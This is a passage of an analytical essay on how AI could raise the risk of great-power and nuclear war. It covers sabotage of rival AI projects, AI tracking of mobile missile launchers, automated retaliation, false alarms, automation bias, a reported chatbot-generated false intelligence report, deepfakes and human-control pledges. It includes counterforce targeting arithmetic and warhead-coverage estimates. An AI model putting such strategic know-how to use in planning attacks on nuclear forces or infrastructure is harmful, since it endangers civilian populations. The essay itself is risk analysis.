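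The proposal tries to control escalation by starting with limited sabotage and placing data centres far from cities. Remote sites would reduce civilian deaths but would not stop the victim from retaliating against power stations or military networks. Mueller notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may remain covert, which makes them hard to deter by threatening punishment. Secrecy also causes problems for the saboteur. The victim may blame a failed training run on faulty software and miss the warning, or blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

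RAND's advice to protect data centres also conflicts directly with relying on the threat of sabotage, which seeks stability by keeping AI projects vulnerable. Better protection makes a surprise strike less attractive, but it weakens that threat. If sabotage would probably fail or cause only a short delay, protection seems the safer choice, because a state that relies on its rival's vulnerability has to keep preparing attacks on that rival's territory.

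*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks and avoid strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than aim to win the race or slow it down. This would reduce the harm a rival could do with a lead, and so weaken the reason to attack before the rival gains one. But measures that one government considers protective may look to another like preparation for a first strike. Mueller's essay therefore includes reassurance, such as transparency or shared technology, alongside protection and threats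 of punishment.

### Where such a conflict would start

Sabotage and war would begin at very different levels of CARMA's scale. The harms below are invented.

| Event | Assumed direct harm | Level by harm | Level by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of a training run | $100 million, no deaths | HSL-1 | HSL-1, if it leads to a diplomatic dispute and small sanctions |
| Missile strike on a large data centre | $20 billion, 50 deaths | HSL-3 | HSL-4, if it counts as major-power conflict in a strategic region |
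| Fighting over Taiwan between China and the United States | 100,000 deaths | HSL-4 | HSL-4, or HSL-5 for a large invasion |
| Nuclear war between them | Tens of millions of deaths or more | HSL-5 or HSL-6 | HSL-6 |

The data-centre strike reaches HSL-3 because of the money lost. Its 50 deaths alone would put it in HSL-2. The main danger, which neither figure measures, is that one great power has openly attacked another's territory. In Kempkey and colleagues' model, the strike already involves rival great powers, and only the pressure to escalate and the failure of diplomacy remain before a great-power war.

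Sabotage that only delays a project could add to that pressure. After a failed cyberattack, the attacker may try again with missiles, and the victim may move its work to better-protected sites and retaliate. Attacks on power supplies or shared computing services could also harm hospitals and armed forces unconnected to the project. Allies could then join the conflict, or either side could mistake the attacks for preparations to disable its nuclear forces.

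Taiwan creates a separate commitment problem because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. A concession that gave China control of those factories could strengthen China in later disputes, so the United States might resist a compromise it would otherwise accept. Powell finds that a small advantage does not make war rational. For patient states, the concession must raise the recipient's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, that is 25 percentage points. Control of the factories might not raise China's chances that much, since they depend on foreign machines and might not survive the fighting.

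Suppose an assessor enters each stage of an escalation separately on CARMA's matrix, and puts the chance of a damaging strike on a data centre within five years at 1 in 10. If one strike in 20 leads to fighting over Taiwan, and one such war in 20 becomes a nuclear war, the chances of those later stages are 1 in 200 and 1 in 4,000. The strike scores 7 at HSL-3, the fighting 6 at HSL-4 and the nuclear war 8 at HSL-6. Nuclear war is the least likely stage but has the highest score, and that score depends on the two 1-in-20 figures, which are guesses that no model of the AI race has yet tested.

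## Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter a nuclear attack. Suppose a government could gain something worth 1 by destroying its rival's nuclear forces, and would lose 100 if the rival hit back. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 in 100. A second-strike capability keeps the chance far higher, so even a government that is losing an arms race has no good reason to strike first. AI could weaken deterrence if it helped an attacker find the weapons meant for retaliation, shoot down the missiles that survived, or block the order to fire.

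### Finding the launchers

States protect their missiles by burying them in hardened silos or by hiding them. An attacker knows where the silos are, and Geist and Lohn (2018) judge in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that accurate weapons undermined the silos' protection long ago. Hiding missiles on mobile trucks or submarines is now the better defence.

A truck carrying nuclear missiles is hard to hit because it can move after the attacker sees it. A missile from another continent takes half an hour to arrive. In that time, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can get up to 20 kilometres away, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys trucks within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 45 warheads to cover that area and be sure of destroying a single truck. But if the attacker can fire from nearby,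 or correct a weapon's course in flight, so that the last sighting is only five minutes old when the warhead lands, the truck can have moved at most 3.3 kilometres. One warhead then covers most of the area where the truck could be.

AI could shorten that delay. Satellites, drones and radio receivers each detect a launcher only intermittently. Software could combine these detections into a continuous track by recognising the truck in an image, matching it with a radio signal and sending a drone for another look. As early as the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn think steady progress with existing techniques may now be enough to make such systems practical.

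Submarines are harder to track. Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and the noise of waves, ships and marine life can drown out a quiet one. Better software can pick out fainter sounds, but only if a sensor has received them. The search area also grows quickly. A day after its last detection, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of 181,000 square kilometres, about three-quarters the size of the United Kingdom. To keep track of it, an attacker would need many more sensors at sea as well as better AI.

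### How many would survive?

If a country has 50 launchers and an attacker finds and destroys each one with the same probability, q, the expected number of survivors is 50 × (1 − q). If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is q^50.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that at least one survives |
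|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

An attacker that destroys nine launchers in ten is almost certain to face retaliation. Even with a success rate of 0.999 per launcher, the chance of retaliation is 5 per cent, five times the most that the government in the opening example would accept. That government would need a success rate of about 0.9998, or one miss in 5,000. Against a larger arsenal of 200 launchers, a rate of 0.999 leaves an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives.

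The few surviving weapons could do enormous damage. The modelled war between the United States and Russia averages about 82,000 direct deaths per weapon. At that rate, five single-warhead missiles would kill around 410,000 people (HSL-4), and one missed submarine with 80 warheads could kill over six million (HSL-5).

The table assumes independence, meaning that whether one launcher is destroyed doesn't change the odds for the others. If warheads aimed at the same silo were also independent, a few per silo would be enough for a high success rate. If one warhead destroys a silo with probability 0.90, the probability rises to 0.99 with two and 0.999 with three. But if the first warhead missed a truck because the attacker had the wrong location, a second one aimed at the same place will probably miss too.

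The odds are very different when failures share a cause. Suppose the attack depends on one recognition program, which finds all 50 launchers nine times in ten and otherwise finds none. Each launcher still has a 0.90 chance of being destroyed, and the expected number of survivors is still five. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.5 per cent to 90 per cent, and in the other 10 per cent of cases the attacker faces all 50. A reckless government might take that gamble even though it would refuse the one in the first row of the table.

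The attacker has to hit all the launchers at nearly the same moment, because the first explosion warns the other crews, who can scatter or fire.

### Stopping the retaliation

Missile defence matters most after a first strike has destroyed most of the opponent's missiles. A defence that stops each missile with probability 0.80 has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of stopping all 50. But if a first strike destroys each launcher with probability 0.90 beforehand, each original missile has a 2 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that none gets through is then 0.98^50, or 36 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent without the defence. AI might improve such a defence by telling warheads from decoys or by assigning interceptors faster.

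An attacker could also target the command network. A launcher that survives but receives no order is useless for retaliation, at least for a while. Such an attack could disable every launcher at once, which makes it the clearest exception to the independence assumption. Some evidence suggests that decision-makers would be tempted to try it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players with a cyberweapon that could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had one launched a nuclear attack. However, a real attacker could hardly rehearse on the opponent's network without risking discovery, and might not know until too late whether the attack had worked.

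### Is the danger growing?

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. The summary of Lieber's talk of the same name attributes this to major advances in weapons accuracy and remote sensing, both of which began well before the current progress in AI. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal, advice that rivals would probably see as confirming their fears.

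Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine deterrence based on mutual destruction. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace are less alarmed. Rodriguez interviewed them about their *Foreign Affairs* article on the subject in November 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. She titled her summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)* (Rodriguez, 2026). Winter-Levy and Lalwani still expect AI to increase nuclear danger through arms races, riskier nuclear postures and very short response times.

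The sceptics' case is strongest for submarines. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid basis for applying their claim to American missile submarines. If those submarines are safe, the United States can still retaliate after losing every silo. The objection gives little reassurance about Pakistan or North Korea, which keep most of their weapons on land.

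On land, whether launchers survive an attack depends largely on deception. Suppose a country adds 200 convincing decoys to its 50 launchers. An attacker with 100 warheads who can't tell which are real can hit only 40 per cent of the targets, so about 30 real launchers survive. AI could help the attacker identify the decoys, or help the defender build better ones.

Geist and Lohn put this problem to workshops of nuclear and AI specialists in 2017. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could let a state track and target an opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed. It included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to produce fakes that another can't detect. The group argued that most machine-learning methods are inherently open to manipulation, so states could use such tricks to hide their launchers. Participants in a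 later workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI.

These discussions took place in 2017, so the participants' views on the limits of AI are dated. The point about deception is less dated, because an attacker can't test its software against tricks it has never seen. Suppose the attacker's analysts promise a success rate of 0.999 per launcher, but there is a 1 in 5 chance that the defender has a trick that cuts the rate to 0.90. The chance of retaliation then rises from 5 to 24 per cent. Better AI would not remove that doubt unless the attacker also knew what the defender had prepared.

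### Why a false belief can be dangerous

The need for near-certainty restrains a government that is choosing between an attack and peace. In a crisis, though, it may be choosing between striking first and being struck. Suppose it cares only about how many missiles land on its territory. If it strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of its opponent's 50 launchers, it can expect five missiles in reply. If it waits, it can expect 50 × r, where r is the chance that its opponent is about to fire all 50. Striking first looks better once r is above 10 per cent. If the government believes its strike would destroy 99 per cent of the launchers, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and even a vague suspicion could be enough to make striking first look better.

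This very crude calculation ignores famine, allies and any chance of ending the crisis by talking, but it shows why an imperfect counterforce weapon can be dangerous. The limit depends on what the government believes about its weapons, whether or not the belief is true. Geist and Lohn similarly argue that a tracking system needs only to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that is nearly effective might be more dangerous than one that works.

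The target's beliefs matter too. A government that thinks its launchers are visible may plan to fire them as soon as it detects an attack, which would make the false alarms and bad advice discussed in the next section far more dangerous. Geist and Lohn see signs of this in Russia, which once planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles but is now investing in a new one, the Sarmat. The Sarmat's silo would probably not survive an attack without an additional defence system, so Russia would be under pressure to launch early. Russia has also developed a nuclear-powered underwater drone, Status-6, to get around American defences. Geist and Lohn interpret it as a last-ditch means of retaliation, but Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

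Secrecy hinders reassurance, much as it hinders bargaining in Fearon's theory. A government can't prove that it has no secret way of finding its rival's launchers. The United States wants to be able to track the mobile missiles of minor nuclear powers, but Russia and China fear that the same technology could later threaten their own.

Conventional weapons add to the problem because a threat to use them is easier to believe than a nuclear threat. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI-planned strikes on nuclear infrastructure could provoke nuclear retaliation. A regional war could then turn nuclear even if the attacker had used only conventional weapons.

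AI might also help defenders. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that rivals may be able to restore the balance with the same technologies that upset it, though it is not yet clear how. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists often argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. The calculations above support this argument in peacetime, but much less in a crisis.

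### Perimeter

The Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Its answer was a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

1. Once someone had switched it on, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
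2. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
3. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

The officer still had to decide whether to launch. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviet Union reportedly considered a version of Perimeter that would have launched the surviving missiles by itself, but seems to have rejected it. Russian media claim that Perimeter still exists and uses some form of AI.

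A system like this strengthens deterrence against a surprise attack, because killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation. Geist and Lohn point out that large automatic retaliation is ideal for that purpose but likely to lead to disaster in a crisis. Governments in a crisis move their forces to send signals, and they need time to interpret the other side's.

### Would an automated threat work?

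Perimeter was defensive, but in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state could also use automation to protect a conquest. A state's threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe, because the state would invite its own destruction by carrying it out. A leader who hands the decision to a computer may seem less likely to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

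They tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, humans control the launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

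The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated rather than under human control. The MPs' figures for accidents come from *Out of the Loop Again*, an earlier version of the study.

| Outcome | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change, about 39% in both versions |
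| Support for attacking anyway | Down, with 20% strongly opposed instead of 10.9% | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 percentage points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 percentage points | Up | No significant change, 28.2% against 26.3% |

Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make the threat more believable and so make people more willing to back down. Both effects appeared clearly only in the 2023 sample. In 2024, the citizens found the automated threat more believable but were not significantly less willing to attack, while the MPs were less willing to attack but did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other.

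The effect on the MPs is the most relevant to policy, but it is modest. Nine points among 117 people means that about ten or eleven of them changed their minds. The effect is also relative, and between 42 and 47 per cent of citizens in the 2023 sample still supported an attack.

A scenario like this can show whether changing only one part of a threat alters people's answers, but not how a cabinet would act with allies pressing it and its own cities at risk. The participants also did not have to wonder whether the system existed or was switched on, which would be among the first questions in a real crisis. The results do not show that Russia would give up control of its weapons to gain this advantage.

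Even a modest effect could matter to NATO, which deters an invasion of Estonia by making intervention seem likely. If an automated threat made Britain less willing to intervene, it would weaken that deterrent, even though Britain could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. If Britain intervened anyway, a regional war could become nuclear without any further human decision.

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Pranay Vaddi says the United States made a "human in the loop" commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France adopted versions later that year. The American and Chinese presidents issued a simpler joint statement in 2024. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Chris McGuire, another former official, stresses in the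 same discussion that the American policy restricts only the decision to use the weapons, and he wants AI throughout early warning and detection.

None of these pledges covers software that tracks another country's launchers, although that is the use of AI that most directly threatens a country's ability to carry out a second strike. Participants in the 2017 workshops thought such software would be hard to control, but that governments could monitor and limit the sensors it depends on.

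## Could a false alarm, a faked message or bad machine advice set off a nuclear war?

Nuclear-armed states try to detect an attack before it lands. Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars track the missiles later in flight. American and Russian forces can "launch on warning", so a leader can order retaliation as soon as the sensors report missiles on the way. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, notes that an American intercontinental missile can reach its target within half an hour and that nobody can recall it after launch. A leader who wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land has only minutes to decide whether the attack is real.

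On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers.

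On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket engines. Dumbacher writes that the world escaped a possible Soviet counterattack only because of Petrov. That may be too strong, since if he had reported a real attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, though with less time and a wrong report from their own officer.

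Lesser alarms were routine. The 1,152 moderately serious American false alarms that Kempkey and colleagues cite for 1977 to 1984 come from NORAD's records. They were "missile display conferences", calls in which officers evaluated a possible threat. There were 43 in 1977 and 255 in 1983. Officers dismissed almost all the alarms at that stage, and only a handful, including the 1979 alarm, reached more senior commanders. The sensors produced something that needed a second look much more often than the United States came close to war.

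### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that an attack happens once in 1,000 years on average, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it raises one false alarm a year. (All three numbers are invented.) With a for the yearly rate of attacks, d for the share detected and f for the yearly rate of false alarms:

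share of alarms that are real = (a × d) / (a × d + f) = 0.00099 / 1.00099 ≈ 0.1%

About 999 in 1,000 alarms are false, even though the system misses almost no attacks. If it gave only one false alarm per century, about 91 per cent of its alarms would still be false.

A human check can change this a great deal. Suppose an officer checks each alarm against other evidence and rejects 99 per cent of the false alarms, but also 5 per cent of the real ones. The table shows the alarms that would reach the country's leader over 1,000 years.

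| Arrangement | False alarms that reach the leader | Real attacks that reach the leader |
|---|---|---|
| No human check | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| One officer checks every alarm | 10 | 0.94 |
| Two officers check independently, and both must agree | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| One officer accepts half the alarms without checking | 505 | 0.97 |
| Better machine with a tenth of the false alarms, officer checks every alarm | 1 | 0.94 |
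| Better machine, officer accepts half the alarms without checking | About 50 | 0.97 |

The officer makes the system a hundred times safer only if they check every alarm. If the officer trusts the machine half the time, the leader receives a false alarm roughly every two years instead of once a century. The last row is the most relevant to AI. A machine with a tenth of the false alarms, paired with an officer who has come to trust it, sends the leader five times as many false alarms as the old machine with a careful officer. With these numbers, the better machine loses its advantage once the officer skips the check for more than about one alarm in eleven.

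A second officer helps only if the two checks are independent. In 1979 the officers checked with the stations directly, which the training data had not affected. Two officers who read the same AI-written summary of the sensor data would probably make the same mistake.

Suppose a leader launches in response to one in 100 of the false alarms that get through, and a nuclear war between major powers (HSL-6) follows. With a careful officer, the chance of such a war over five years is about 1 in 2,000, which scores 8 on CARMA's risk matrix. If the officer skips half the checks, the chance rises to about 1 in 40, but the score rises only to 9.

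Alarms are also more likely to be real when political tension is high. In a week when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, an unchecked alarm from the original system has about a 34 per cent chance of being real, compared with 0.1 per cent in an ordinary week. The 34 per cent figure is well above the 10 per cent at which the government in the earlier first-strike calculation would prefer to fire first, so one unchecked alarm in such a week could lead it to do so.

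### Do people check the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

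If the same holds for soldiers, a short course could do harm by moving them from distrust to over-reliance. The US Department of Defense is distributing AI tools quickly and in December 2025 launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its employees. But the experiment's participants were ordinary adults with nothing serious at stake, while warning officers train for years and know what a mistake would mean. The experiment is therefore good evidence that over-reliance depends on knowledge, but weak evidence about how often a trained officer would skip a check.

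A reported case from 2026 shows what over-reliance can look like in practice. During the war with Iran that spring, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report described its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises how the mistake happened:

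1. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot to examine information from the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. Officials treated it as ordinary intelligence. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board.
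5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it, and called the operation off.

The story rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial one. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is hard to judge, because China might have answered a boarding with a protest and sanctions (HSL-1 on CARMA's scale) or with force. The human check worked, but very late. The third step is the most worrying because once the finding looked like any other intelligence report, its readers had no reason to be more suspicious of it than usual.

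### Where AI is entering nuclear command

Much of nuclear command and control is secret, so it helps to separate what officials have confirmed from what analysts infer. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. This confirms that AI analyses data for the command that runs American nuclear forces, but not which data or whether any of it feeds into missile warning.

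In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides nuclear command into five functions and judges how risky AI would be in each.

| Function | What the United States already does | What AI might add | Long's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the situation | Processes infrared and radar data with a high degree of automation | Combining sensor data with past launches and intelligence on enemy readiness | Modest extra risk of false alarms |
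| Making the decision | Gives the president a binder of reference material, the "Black Book" | An interactive display, then software that recommends options | Riskier with each step |
| Planning | Sorts satellite images with machine learning, partly for targeting | New attack options drawn up during a crisis | Towards the less risky end |
| Managing the forces | Handles logistics, maintenance and readiness | Predicting faults, updating software and codes | Low risk |
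| Directing the forces | Sends orders by landline and radio | Rerouting messages, or reassigning missiles to targets during a war | From fairly low to very high |

The second column is largely on record, while the third consists of possibilities.

Support work and decision-making may not stay separate. Participants in the Federation's meeting worried about "function creep", in which a tool brought in for support is gradually used for more sensitive work without a new review. A program that sorts satellite images for planners could start flagging launcher movements for a crisis team. There may be few rules to prevent this. Jon Wolfsthal, then the Federation's director of global risk, told Politico, in a comment relayed by Futurism, that as far as his group could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how AI should be used in nuclear command.

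### Could AI make warning safer?

Long thinks AI would probably add only a modest risk of false alarms compared with the risk from today's semi-automated system. AI is good at combining many kinds of data quickly, and the United States has records of many missile launches to train it on. He also suggests that using machines to sort satellite images may reduce mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In the invented example above, AI that cut false alarms tenfold would help a great deal as long as the officer still checked every alarm.

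AI might also help in less direct ways. A system that recognised within seconds that a warning came from a training tape of a Soviet-style attack, or from a glint of sunlight, would give leaders more time to think. Better monitoring of an opponent's bases could show that its forces were at rest, which would be evidence that an alarm was false.

Dumbacher wants to keep AI out of early warning altogether. Nobody has launched a nuclear attack since 1945, so engineers would have to train a detection system on missile tests, space-tracking data and synthetic data. She thinks such a system could "hallucinate" an attack, and that its operators might be unable to work out why.

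Long and Dumbacher may both be right about the data. Software can learn from records of past launches what a rocket looks like, but not what the start of a nuclear war looks like. The Soviet satellites failed in 1983 because of an unusual combination of sunlight and cloud, and a program trained on ordinary days could fail for a similar reason. Petrov also reasoned, independently of any sensor, that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. It is probably safest to use AI to look for reasons to doubt an alarm, and to require other evidence before anyone believes one. Such a program could still make a serious mistake by leading officers to dismiss a real attack, but a country with a secure second-strike capability can survive that mistake better than the mistake of believing a false alarm.

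AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* states the sceptical view in its title. Most people who worry about AI in nuclear warning would agree that a human is likely to give the order, but they worry about what that human will have been told.

### Faked messages

A deepfake is a convincing but false video, image or recording. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023 another made people believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare full mobilisation. Neither changed the course of the war. Zelensky could appear in public and deny the video, but leaders who receive a nuclear warning have very little time to wait for a denial.

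Dumbacher describes two ways a fake video could contribute to a false alarm, even though it can't make missiles appear on radar. First, American officials trying to verify an attack look at foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news as well as satellite data, so a fake could mislead them. Second, a fake could reach the president directly on their phone. Donald Trump and his close advisers sometimes repost deepfakes, and a US president does not have to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear attack. Dumbacher worries that a leader who had just watched a fake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an American ally.

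In the earlier calculation, an unchecked alarm in an ordinary week has a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. Suppose a faked speech convinces a leader that the chance of an attack this week is 1 in 100. If a false alarm then happens by coincidence, the leader will think it has a 34 per cent chance of being real, although the true chance has not changed. A deepfake would therefore be most dangerous when combined with something else, such as a sensor fault, a military exercise or a clash at sea.

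A war caused by a deepfake alone seems unlikely. No known deepfake has brought a nuclear-armed state close to launching, and experienced officials will distrust a video that no other source supports. But a hostile government or group could release many fakes during a crisis at little cost, and only one would need to coincide with a false alarm.

### Speed and overload

Accurate information can be dangerous too. In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official suspects that the other side is preparing for something worse. The official could be wrong, because a country that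 disperses its launchers for protection can look much like one that is getting ready to fire.

More information can mean more mistakes even when each report is more reliable. Suppose a crisis team has time to check 20 reports properly. If it receives 20 reports and 5 per cent are wrong, it can catch the one error. If AI delivers 200 reports and only 2 per cent are wrong, there are four errors, and on average 3.6 of them are among the 180 reports the team has no time to check.

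Speed also removes pauses that can be useful. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slow responses can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels takes time and encourages restraint. In 1979 the officers needed six minutes to find the mistake, so a process that produced a recommendation in one minute would have reached the wrong answer unless it also shortened the check.

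Slovic and Lin also worry about how people respond to accurate numbers. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner, with no further deaths of American troops. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent in the first group and only slightly lower, at 27.6 per cent, in the second. Slovic and Lin call this effect psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims.

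The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, apparently because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate.

The experiment involved no AI and surveyed members of the public, not a president with advisers, but it suggests that the set of options can affect a decision even when every fact is correct. The Arms Control Association warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. A program that added one extreme strike to every list could make a limited nuclear attack more attractive without giving any false figures. Human staff can do the same, deliberately or not, but a president can at least ask them why an option is on the list.

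### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first such statement their two countries had made together. This political commitment does not define control or provide a way to check whether either side keeps it, and it covers only the last step, the decision to use the weapons.

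France and Britain have a broader policy, which promises human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review used very similar words about the president's decisions. "Informing" could cover early warning and intelligence, but the policies do not explain which actions are critical.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, is wider still. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies. The preamble mentions shortened response times, distorted decision-making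 and automation bias, dangers that a promise about the final decision does not address.

The Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution on 1 December 2025, with 118 states in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining. The United Nations record lists the nine as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. Three of the six nuclear-armed opponents already promise human control, so the vote doesn't prove that these states want machines to decide. They may object to outside scrutiny of their command systems, or to a text that covers far more than the final decision. The subject is on the agenda again for the session that began in September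 2026.

American law adds fairly little. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This policy is a barrier to automatic launch, but it does not specify how reliable a warning program must be, or whether the president must be told that AI wrote part of a briefing.

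### What a pledge leaves open

Suppose a warning program wrongly reports an attack, another program summarises the evidence, and a third lists four responses, all military. A president reads the screen for three minutes and chooses one. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement and probably the American law. Whether it would satisfy the French and British policy depends on whether someone who approves a summary is "involved" in informing the decision. Humans were also in charge throughout the Chinese ship case, and the false report still put aircraft in the air.

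The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* makes the same point about control when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to do without them. It recommends that governments periodically hold comprehensive, independent fail-safe reviews to protect nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The Initiative thinks AI may have made both assumptions unsafe.

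A review of this kind should test the officer and the machine together, as participants in the Federation's meeting also recommended. It could feed realistic false alarms into a closed copy of the warning system and record how often officers accept them. To be 95 per cent confident that officers wrongly accept fewer than one false alarm in 100, a reviewer would need about 300 independent drills with no mistakes, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Officers who suspect a drill may also check more carefully than usual, so the true error rate could be higher than the drills suggest.

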